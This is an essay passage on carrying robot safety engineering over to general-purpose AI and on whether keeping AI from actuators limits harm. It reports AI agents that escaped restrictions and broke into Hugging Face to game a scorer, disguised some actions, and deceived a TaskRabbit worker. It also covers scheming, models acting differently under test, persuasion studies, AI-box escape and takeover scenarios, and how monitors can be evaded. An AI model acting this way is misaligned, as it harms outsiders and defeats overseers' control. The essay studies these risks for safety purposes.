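The alarm can lose its independence even if the AI cannot alter it. An operator who sees the plant only through the AI's summaries may believe a reassuring explanation and ignore the alarm. The relief valve is the hardest layer for software to defeat, because a spring holds it shut and pressure pushes it open. But the valve only keeps the vessel from bursting, so if the contents are toxic, the plant also needs equipment to catch or burn what the valve releases.

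The Toronto laboratory had a harmless version of the same weakness. About 20 minutes after approving the experiments, the researcher raised the limit from 20 injections to 30 in order to measure every sample. The interface offered no way to amend an approved limit, so the change went straight into the record, bypassing the approval procedure. Liu and colleagues report this as a limitation. The agent did not make the change, and the approved series used only 20 injections, so the higher limit made no difference. But a limit is a layer of protection only if everyone has to use the approval procedure to change it, and people will look for a way around a procedure that cannot handle ordinary changes of plan.

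### Screening orders at remote laboratories

These layers guard against mistakes and faults, but they do little about a customer who asks a laboratory to do something harmful with instruments that work properly. In a commentary on AutoDNA quoted by Turner, James Zou writes that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity" and calls for experiments to be screened before they run. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, agrees that the laboratory would need a biosecurity plan with human authorisation and a way to pause experiments.

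Screening is especially important at cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments for customers who may never visit. RAND published an overview of 15 such laboratories in April 2025, according to its *Terrorism Risk Management* page. Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) opened its own cloud laboratory, which has more than 70 instruments, to customers through a web browser in March 2026. Its AI agent reads a protocol in ordinary language and works out whether the equipment can run it and at what price, but these checks don't determine whether the laboratory should run it.

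Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025), in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, warn that limited screening may not deter a determined customer who hides their identity and intentions. They add that a cloud lab would usually help with only some steps of a weapons programme. Turner similarly cautions that AutoDNA worked only with DNA and related molecules and did not show that a novice could do dangerous work.

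A check can cover the customer, the materials or the experiment. Emerald Cloud Lab checks commands against authorised experiments, according to *Safe-SDL*. This stops an intruder or a faulty agent from running something else, but someone still has to decide which experiments to authorise. They have to judge each one in context, because the same step may be part of making a vaccine or a weapon.

Suppose a laboratory receives 10,000 orders a year, one of them malicious, and its screen catches 90% of malicious orders but wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. The screen would flag about 100 legitimate orders a year, so a flagged order would have less than a 1% chance of being malicious. The laboratory should not refuse flagged orders automatically, but a specialist could review them at a rate of about two a week. The workload would grow if an AI agent submitted every mixture as a separate order,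 since flagging 1% of GPT-5's 29,527 mixtures would mean about 295 reviews in six months. Approving a series of experiments with fixed limits, as in Toronto, would avoid most of that work.

Responsibility for these checks is divided among different parties. Screening by suppliers of synthetic DNA is one model for organising them. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace this screening to private efforts that began after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) describes proposals for cloud laboratories to follow this model by verifying their customers and forming a security consortium.

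The record of DNA suppliers is also a reason not to rely on voluntary screening. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, notes that American rules improve screening for federally funded research but do not bind every private supplier. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) finds that many suppliers elsewhere, particularly in poorer countries, have no explicit duty to screen. Desktop DNA synthesisers bypass the suppliers, so *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives manufacturers responsibility for building screening into the machines.

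Cloud laboratories may also have duties under export controls, which restrict the transfer of technology that could help make weapons. Brockmann and colleagues find that new biotechnology companies often know little about these duties. The rules are harder to apply when a customer in one country designs an experiment that robots carry out in another.

The laboratory's operator is the best candidate for final responsibility for each order. The developer of the AI model may see only a conversation, and a DNA supplier only a sequence, but the operator can see the customer, the materials and the instructions together, and can refuse the order before anything runs. Governments would still have to make screening compulsory, or a customer refused by one laboratory could go to another that doesn't screen. The operator also needs to keep the screen separate from the agent that plans the experiments.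 If the agent can approve its own orders, the screen no longer counts as a layer of protection, as with the alarm and the trip in the reactor.

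## How far robot safety engineering transfers to general-purpose AI

Relief valves and protective stops work because engineers knew what could go wrong and built something simple to prevent it. They know much less about what could go wrong with general-purpose AI, since the same system may both write software and direct a delivery robot.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks at transfer in the opposite direction, from digital AI to machines. Of the 24 elements of AI governance it compares, two carry over unchanged, 17 need reformulating, and five, including physical safety, have no digital counterpart. The comparison is only illustrative, but it suggests that the two fields share more aims than methods that either could adopt unchanged.

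### Five assumptions

Robot safety engineering usually assumes that:

1. Engineers know what the machine is for.
2. They can list its hazards.
3. The machine has a safe state.
4. Safeguards fail independently of the controller.
5. Failures are random or come from a traceable fault, and are not choices made by a capable system.

Suppose a hospital gives a general-purpose AI agent access to its email, supply orders and delivery robots. The agent's developer may not know about the hospital, and so may not have assessed this use. Engineers can define the agent's intended use only if the hospital restricts it to a narrow operational design domain and enforces the limits from outside the model.

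The hazards are also harder to list. A robot arm's movements can injure people in only a few ways, such as hitting, crushing or trapping them. A general-purpose agent could order the wrong drug, email a diagnosis to a stranger or park a robot in front of a fire exit, and each new tool adds possibilities. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find it unclear which hazardous events the developers of the most capable models should consider. One proposal they discuss covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars, which would leave out a model whose flattery slowly harms its users.

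A safe state is often easier to find for software than for a robot. A humanoid can fall when it is stopped. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) observes that research on legged robots aims to keep them upright or limit the damage from a fall, and does not address certified protective stops. If a hospital pauses an AI agent, the agent simply sends no more emails. But the pause does not cancel a drug order that has already gone out, and if the agent was moving patient records between two systems, some may end up in neither.

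Independence is harder to achieve for general-purpose AI. A robot's laser scanner has nothing in common with the program that stacks crates. OpenAI monitors its models partly with classifiers that read a model's internal activity and pass concerns to automated investigators, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The investigators examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that a model is easier to catch if it writes out its intention to cheat, so the model partly determines how well its monitor works.

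These monitors are also much slower than a protective stop. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, its teams should then pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes.

The weakest of the five assumptions is that failures are faults rather than choices. Suppose two safeguards each have a gap 1% of the time, independently of each other. Both gaps are open at one moment in 10,000, so a random fault will rarely get through. An agent that tries at 10,000 random moments has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and an agent that can tell when both gaps are open needs only one attempt. If a system searches for actions that reach its goal, and some of those actions go around a safeguard, that is enough to call this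 a choice without a theory of machine intentions.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. In September, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

Security engineers are used to opponents who look for gaps, so their methods suit this problem better than failure rates do. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its research systems. Such a test can reveal a gap, but how much a clean result shows depends on how skilled the attackers are. The test also doesn't give engineers a failure rate that they can multiply by others.

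### Overriding a complex controller with a simple one

Runtime assurance is the robot safety method most likely to transfer to general-purpose AI. A complex controller runs the machine and a simple, verified controller can override it, so engineers do not have to show that the complex one is always right.

The best-known version is the simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Engineers first work out the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. A separate decision module checks, many times a second, whether the complex controller's next command could take the machine out of that set. If so, the simple controller takes over. The module has to switch while the simple controller still has enough time to act. In the Uber crash in Tempe, the operator had only a fifth of a second left when the alarm sounded.

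*Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control* (2025) applies this idea to heavy wheeled robots. A neural network controls the robot as long as the robot's motion stays close enough to the commanded motion. In one run, a disturbance after 82 seconds pushed the error past the limit. A switch that does not switch back by itself then replaced the network with a controller whose stability is mathematically guaranteed. The second controller's error limits eventually settle at twice the width of the network's, so the guarantee came with some loss of accuracy.

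The guarantee covers how well the robot follows its commands, not whether the commands make sense. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that a stable controller may faithfully carry out an unsafe objective. If the complex controller runs in a distant data centre, engineers must also certify the handover to the local controller. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls this an unsolved problem because existing functional safety standards do not cover control loops that pass through the cloud.

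A control barrier function adjusts commands continuously instead of switching controllers. Engineers choose a quantity *h* that is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the boundary. The rule is

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α* × *h*

where *α* sets how quickly the machine may approach the boundary. For a robot that must stay half a metre from a person, *h* is the distance minus 0.5 metres. If *α* is 1 per second, the rule becomes

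approach speed ≤ 1 per second × (distance − 0.5 m)

A filter limits the robot's approach speed to 1.5 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres and 0.5 metres per second at 1 metre, and prevents any approach at half a metre. These limits apply however large or unpredictable the model controlling the robot is. If the model outputs a command for 1.2 metres per second at 2 metres, the filter leaves it unchanged. If the command is for 2 metres per second, the filter lowers it to 1.5. With many joints and several limits, the filter selects the permitted command closest to the model's original command.

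The robot must also be physically able to obey the rule. If a person 1 metre away walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, it has to back away at 1.1 metres per second, which it cannot do with a wall behind it.

The filter also acts on the distance the sensors report. If they overestimate it by 30 centimetres, the robot will stop 20 centimetres from the person instead of 50. Engineers can add a margin for an error of known size, but a margin won't help if the sensors miss a person altogether.

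Some instructions, such as a nurse telling the robot "Do not alarm the patient," can't be expressed as a distance to measure. Designers could limit the robot's speed near beds, but a slow robot carrying a syringe may still frighten someone. They could also train a model to estimate alarm from the patient's face and use that estimate as *h*. The filter would keep the estimate within bounds, but the estimate could be wrong and the patient terrified. Even with barrier functions, most of contextual safety therefore depends on the model's judgement.

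In one respect, this kind of filter suits software agents better than robots, because many of the quantities that matter are exact and free of sensor error. If an agent must leave at least $500 in an account, a filter can cap each payment at the balance minus $500. But the filter must handle payments one at a time. Otherwise two agents could both read a balance of $2,000, each pay out $1,500, and leave the account $1,000 overdrawn.

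Doshi, Kang and Hong (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose enforceable rules on where an agent's data may go and in what order it may use its tools. For example, a rule could forbid an agent from deleting a database until a separate backup exists. They hope to provide formal guarantees and rely less on users confirming each step. But rules against alarming a patient or misleading the patient's family remain hard to enforce.

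### Standards for learned components

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report numbered TR 5469, covers three ways in which AI and safety functions can meet:

- AI can be part of the safety function, like a learned person-detector that triggers a stop.
- A conventional safety function can guard equipment that AI controls, as in runtime assurance.
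- Engineers can use AI to design a safety function.

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) describes using a language model in design. The model translates ISO 13849 into a formula that requires the robot to reach a safe state before a person can cross the remaining distance. The procedure aborts if the formula is inconsistent. However, a model that misreads the standard could still produce a consistent formula, and the robot would then reliably enforce the wrong rule.

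TR 5469 sorts AI technologies into those that existing safety standards can handle, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods are yet known. But the report only offers guidance and sets no mandatory requirements, according to the certification company Nemko.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, will set requirements. According to BSI, the new series keeps the scope of TR 5469, with details on machine learning and general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. Germany's DIN lists the project for the part containing the requirements as having begun in February 2025 on its page *Artificial intelligence*.

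Standards for vehicles and other autonomous products have also begun to cover AI. ISO (2024) published PAS 8800 on how to apply ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, to AI systems. The survey by Feng and colleagues cites the third edition of UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that requires a safety case but not a specific failure rate.

None of these documents gives engineers an accepted way to show that a large learned policy meets a safety integrity level (SIL). One obstacle is defining success. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) quotes a standard definition of functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on the "correct functioning" of safety-related systems. Engineers can define correct functioning in a sentence for a stop switch, but nobody can do so for a policy that turns any instruction and any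 camera image into movement.

A SIL also requires evidence against design faults. Programmers can trace a written requirement to the lines of code that carry it out, and a reviewer can check them. A learned policy has no such lines, because training spreads its behaviour over billions of numbers.

Even a measured failure rate may hold only at the site where it was measured. Suppose a person-detector misses one wheelchair user in ten and hardly anyone else. It might seem excellent in a factory without wheelchair users. In a hospital where one passes every hour, the same software would miss someone every ten hours on average, without having broken or changed. That rate is a thousand times the highest allowed for PL a, the lowest performance level.

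Engineers might eventually overcome these obstacles for a small, frozen detector with one job in one kind of building. The obstacles are much harder to overcome for a large policy that accepts new tasks, but its developers can still add a conventional protective stop, which can have a safety integrity level (SIL).

The standards for robots also leave out abilities that a general-purpose model needs. *ARC* notes that ISO's robot standards assess physical behaviour, such as the force of a collision, but not whether a system recognises the limits of its authority, copes with ambiguous instructions or declines when it should. IEEE has projects on benchmarks for AI agents and on evaluating embodied AI, but *ARC* finds that none yet produces a certifiable assessment for systems in use.

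### Finding hazards without failure rates

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, and her colleagues developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis. Its users look for ways a command could cause harm even if every part works, rather than estimating how often parts fail.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages of hazard analysis. First, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, including people, teams, programs and AI agents. Third, they identify how each command on the diagram could be unsafe. Fourth, they work out what could cause each unsafe command.

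For the command that deleted PocketOS's data, the third stage might look like this.

| How the command could be unsafe | Deleting a storage volume |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Records that the company promised to erase remain |
| Someone gives it | The only copy of a live database disappears |
| Wrong time or order | Deletion starts before a new backup is complete |
| Wrong duration | The hold before final deletion ends over a long weekend, when nobody is watching |

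At PocketOS the access token worked and Railway's API carried out a valid command, so a search for broken parts would have found nothing. STPA instead leads to a constraint that no deletion may take effect if it would destroy the only copy of the data, though this is easy to see after the accident. Mylius cites better evidence from a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects and judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. They also made this judgement in hindsight, but it concerns real software.

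Mylius finds that the leading AI developers mention workshops, internal discussions and forecasts in their safety frameworks but describe no systematic way to identify hazards. After applying STPA to an example, Mylius concludes that it can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA to the process of developing an AI system and tries the adapted method in three case studies.

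The analysis depends on an accurate diagram. If an agent finds an unexpected route to the internet, the diagram will be missing a connection, so analysts have to update it whenever an agent gains a tool or someone discovers such a route.

Language models could take over some of this work, as Mylius suggests, but they bring their own hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool in which a language model performs STPA. The hazards include unlogged model calls, a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report emailed before errors are resolved. The paper presents 21 principles for the analysis and eight for the system around it.

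### Safety cases for frontier models

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries such as aviation and healthcare later adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models likewise explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

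Feakins and colleagues object that much of the work on AI safety cases uses the term without following the engineering practice. An engineering safety case starts with the first design decisions and continues until the system is retired. In many proposals for AI, developers instead start with a finished model and justify releasing it on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft's safety depends on decisions engineers make throughout its development, so tests without a crash are not enough to show that it is safe to fly. Developers can't justify AI safety cases by pointing to aviation if they leave out the methods that aviation uses.

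OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, addresses part of this objection. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power.

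The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that another team member would look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent, and the training team would have to respond. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would have a veto. If nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The company would also need a plan for pausing every affected run if someone found a problem that undermined the safety case, such as a new vulnerability.

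The automatic pause is close to good robot practice because it does not depend on anyone noticing the danger. The vetoes are less independent, since the people who hold them work for the company. Auditors and a board committee would have access to the documents, but neither is a regulator that can refuse permission. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. In November OpenAI described separate safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public.

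In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi considers the proposal far better than current practice if OpenAI fully carries it out. But he does not think that doing everything on the list would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI, and he worries that the proposal relies on listing risks, since a capable system may do something not on the list.

### Keeping the discipline without the numbers

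Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for general-purpose models but think other parts of safety engineering will carry over. Developers can identify hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest and record who accepted the remaining risk, all without needing a failure rate. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme has an excellent record and does not accept predicted probabilities as evidence.

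However, borrowed terms may give false assurance. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the company had already decided. They also see a potential counterpart to safety integrity levels (SILs) in the levels that AI companies use, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. The similarity is misleading because a SIL grades how reliable a safeguard is, whereas an AI Safety Level depends mainly on how dangerous a model's capabilities are. A higher AI Safety Level therefore does not mean a safer model.

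A low failure rate in testing can be misleading for an AI model. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own ends, from over 10% to under 1%. Unlike a relief valve, however, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, so the lower rate may not hold in ordinary use.

An official label can also make a document sound like more than it is. In June 2024 India adopted TR 5469 as a national standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), but the text is unchanged and is still guidance.

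One way to tell whether a safety process is more than paperwork is to check whether it ever stops anything. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to push ahead without permission. Evidence can therefore stop a release, even at a company under strong commercial pressure. But the decision rested on test results, so it does not show that a written safety case would catch a problem the tests had missed.

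The case for applying robot safety engineering to general-purpose AI is stronger than the case against it, as long as developers who borrow its terms do not claim the reliability those terms imply for a valve or a protective stop. Some of its methods transfer more fully than others.

| Method | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | Transfers | It needs no failure rates and can treat people and AI agents as controllers, but analysts must keep the diagram up to date |
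| Safety cases | Transfer in part | The form of argument carries over, but strong evidence about how a capable model will behave is still lacking |
| Runtime assurance | Transfers in part | It can enforce limits that a simple program can measure, such as distance, force, spending or access |
| Independent safeguards | Transfer in part | They work against mistakes, but a system that searches for gaps also calls for security testing |
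| Stopping in a safe state | Transfers in part | Software is often easy to pause, but a pause does not reverse what it has already done |
| Operational design domains | Transfer in part | They need a narrow use and enforcement from outside the model |
| PL and SIL for the model itself | Do not transfer | Nobody can fully specify correct behaviour, and failure rates change with the task and setting |

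## Whether withholding actuators limits the harm from misaligned AI

The methods borrowed from robotics all assume that someone has already put a general-purpose AI system in charge of something. A simpler precaution is to keep such systems away from machines altogether. This might limit the harm from misaligned AI even if nobody can tell which systems are misaligned. The argument has four steps:

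1. Grave harm requires physical effects.
2. An AI system without actuators can cause physical effects only through people, or through machines that someone else has connected.
3. Those routes are slow, visible or easy to close.
4. Withholding actuators therefore limits the harm that a misaligned system can do.

PAISI accepts much of this reasoning and uses it to warn about robots. An AI system with a harmful aim often "must convince a human to act on its behalf", whereas a capable robot could collect the parts of a weapon, assemble it and put it in place without help. But PAISI also concedes that the leading AI systems could currently get a person to do a physical task more easily than they could do it with a robot. If so, withholding robots today blocks the route that a system with a harmful aim would be less likely to take.

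### Harm without machinery

The first premise is true in the sense that every death has a physical cause, but that cause can be as ordinary as a nurse giving the dose shown in a falsified record. Some grave losses, such as emptied savings accounts or stolen medical histories, involve no injury, and they can be as permanent as physical harm.

In July 2026, AI agents attacked outside organisations without controlling any actuators. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software vulnerabilities, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions. They broke into OpenAI's research systems, an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and Hugging Face. They ran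 code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that turned out to be impossible. They apparently attacked the company to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score anyway. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment but still took part.

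The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and left much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable", so their counts are approximate. Still, the incident is strong evidence that an AI system can act against outsiders without actuators. It injured nobody, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, so it is not an example of grave harm. But an AI system with similar access to a hospital's network could do much more damage, and a safety policy based on the assumption that software can't cause grave harm would not address that risk.

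### Borrowing people's hands

When harm does require a physical act, an AI system may be able to persuade someone to carry it out. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a model or a person who argued for it.

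The models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

The models seem to be more persuasive than the debaters because they provide more information. They replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made a model write about as slowly and briefly as a person, it was no more persuasive than debaters with extra coaching. Operators could therefore make a model less persuasive by limiting how much it writes and how fast, whether or not it has actuators.

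The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the models' average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months the models had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

Giving away part of a small bonus is very different from doing something dangerous for a stranger. Outside a paid study, an AI system would also have to reach people and hold their attention. But a system that needs only one accomplice can ignore the average person and look for an unusually willing one. It is unclear how much the system would gain from tailoring its messages to that person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews conflicting studies of such tailoring, one of which found a significant benefit and another only a small one.

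An AI system that can pay people to act for it may not need to persuade them. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes a test in which the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to be a person with poor eyesight. Researchers helped the model use the site, so the test is stronger evidence that it could deceive someone than that it could organise a job by itself. But couriers and contractors work for customers they never meet, and they seldom ask what a job is for.

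A pending lawsuit alleges that a chatbot nearly caused violence through conversation alone. According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who had died by suicide, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini on 4 March 2026. The complaint alleges that Gemini convinced Gavalas it was a conscious being that loved him, and sent him on "missions". The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini* reports that he allegedly drove more than 90 minutes to a storage facility near Miami's airport with knives and tactical gear. He was supposed to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot and stage an accident that would leave no witnesses. According to the complaint, the only reason the attack did not happen was that no truck appeared.

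Google told CBS News that it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm. Google also said that Gemini had made clear to Gavalas that it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times (*Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*).

PAISI argues that if an AI-controlled robot had been in Gavalas's place, the human bottleneck would not have prevented the harm. The case is a poor example of that bottleneck because, according to the complaint, Gavalas went where Gemini sent him, and a robot would have waited for the same missing truck. If the allegations are true, they are a reason not to count on people to refuse an AI's instructions. But they remain unproven, and the behaviour of one very vulnerable man is weak evidence of how often other people would comply.

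### Machines that someone else connected

An AI system could also cause physical effects by taking over other people's machines, as human attackers have done. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, even though the plant's control systems were not connected to the internet. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. In December 2015, intruders in the networks of three Ukrainian electricity distributors cut off power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. Another attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour.

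So software can damage machinery that its owners never meant it to control. But these operations required teams of people with detailed knowledge of particular plants, probably working for governments, and the intruders of 2015 had spent months in the distributors' networks. The attacks are therefore not evidence that an AI system could do the same alone. The intrusions of 2026 make this more plausible, since OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws, although these were in ordinary software rather than industrial equipment.

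The Ukrainian distributors restored power by sending staff to substations to operate the switches by hand. If networked robots had done that work, the attackers might have taken over the robots too. Withholding actuators from one AI system therefore achieves less as people connect more machines to networks for other purposes. PAISI expects many robots to run their models on board to avoid delays, which it thinks will make them harder to protect against hacking than models on a company's own servers.

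### Slow, visible and closable routes

An AI that has to act through people can be limited by their lack of skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned about half to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

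The people with AI got further in most of the individual steps. 69% of them succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of the people without AI. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people completed the core sequence that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

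Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Its participants were also beginners who had to work out what to ask. A misaligned system might hire a trained technician, use an automated laboratory, or direct someone step by step through a camera and an earpiece. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, METR's Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee agree that AI could direct people in this last way well before robots could replace them.

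Every person an AI system approaches is also a possible witness. Suppose that it asks strangers to do something obviously dangerous, and that one in 1,000 agrees while one in 100 reports the request. The chance that someone agrees before anyone reports it is

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 9%

If the request seems innocent, such as collecting a parcel, perhaps one person in five agrees and only one in 1,000 reports it. The chance is then

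0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.001) ≈ 99.5%

These figures are invented, but the need for accomplices restrains an AI system much less if the system can hide what a task is for.

A warning also has to reach someone who understands it. OpenAI's agents left their first unauthorised message for one another on 12 May and reached the internet on 26 May. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know about the message board. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the whole operation came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message and eight days after the agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

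The agents' own records were not fully reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. This may well be true, but the company was judging its own guardrails after the event.

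Closing one route did not stop the agents for long. After they overloaded a shared server in early July, OpenAI removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. In OpenAI's timeline, the entry for the rebuilt server is dated 8 July, and the agents found another way onto the internet that same day. On 11 July they first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and by the next day they had administrator-level control of several groups of them.

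The third premise is more convincing for routes that depend on people than for those that run through networks. Recruiting and instructing people takes time even for a fast AI system, whereas AI agents can search a network for weaknesses as fast as they can run.

### Why confinement might fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, doubted that even a much stricter form of confinement would work. In 2002 he considered an AI in a sealed computer that could only exchange text with one person. To test whether such an AI could talk its way out, he played its part in online conversations with volunteers who were sure they would not release it. The first two let him out. He later wrote that he had played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

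Five games are weak evidence, especially since Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, but his reasoning does not depend on them. If a person can sometimes talk a gatekeeper into opening the box, a far more intelligent system should succeed more often.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* describes how an AI with only an internet connection might gain the ability to act physically. It designs microscopic machines, orders the ingredients from commercial laboratories, and gets one person to combine them through payment, blackmail or deception. Those machines build better ones, and the AI no longer needs human help. The weakest part of this scenario is the assumption that an AI could get such a design right with very few physical experiments. If it needed years of trial and error, it would need many helpers and laboratories,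 and people would have many chances to notice.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also considers the human gatekeeper a weak point. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he distinguishes physical confinement from limits on the information the system can send out. Tighter limits make the system safer but less useful, and a system that cannot affect the world at all is not worth building. Bostrom concludes that limiting what a superintelligent system can do is at best a temporary aid, because people will eventually want to use it and will then have to depend on its goals.

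Withholding actuators restrains an AI much less than either kind of box does, because popular AI models talk to hundreds of millions of people and many agents can use the internet. If Yudkowsky and Bostrom are right about boxes, a far more capable system could easily work around the lack of a robot arm. But their arguments depend on that large gap in ability, so they are weaker reasons to give up on restraining current systems.

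### Dependence on human labour

Withholding robots from the whole economy looks more useful than withholding them from any single AI system. AI runs in data centres that need electricity and repairs, and people still do much of the work that keeps them running. In a January 2026 post, Ajeya Cotra points out that if AI systems killed everyone before they could do this work themselves, "they would be taking themselves down with us".

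This dependence would end with what Cotra calls a self-sufficient AI population, which would include the chips, power plants, mines, factories and robots that AI systems need to keep making copies of themselves if every human suddenly died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance within 20 years below 10%.

Lee doubts that robots will soon match human hands or work for years without expensive repairs. The remaining jobs are scattered around the world, from a mine in Chile to a telephone pole or a crawl space, so a few well-equipped sites would not be enough. Much of what chip workers in Taiwan know about their machines isn't in any textbook. Cotra replies that control systems hold robots back more than their bodies do. She expects companies to train AI on the most valuable physical tasks, and thinks more capable systems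 could learn the rest by experiment. She also thinks tiny, partly biological machines might make AI self-sufficient before ordinary robots do.

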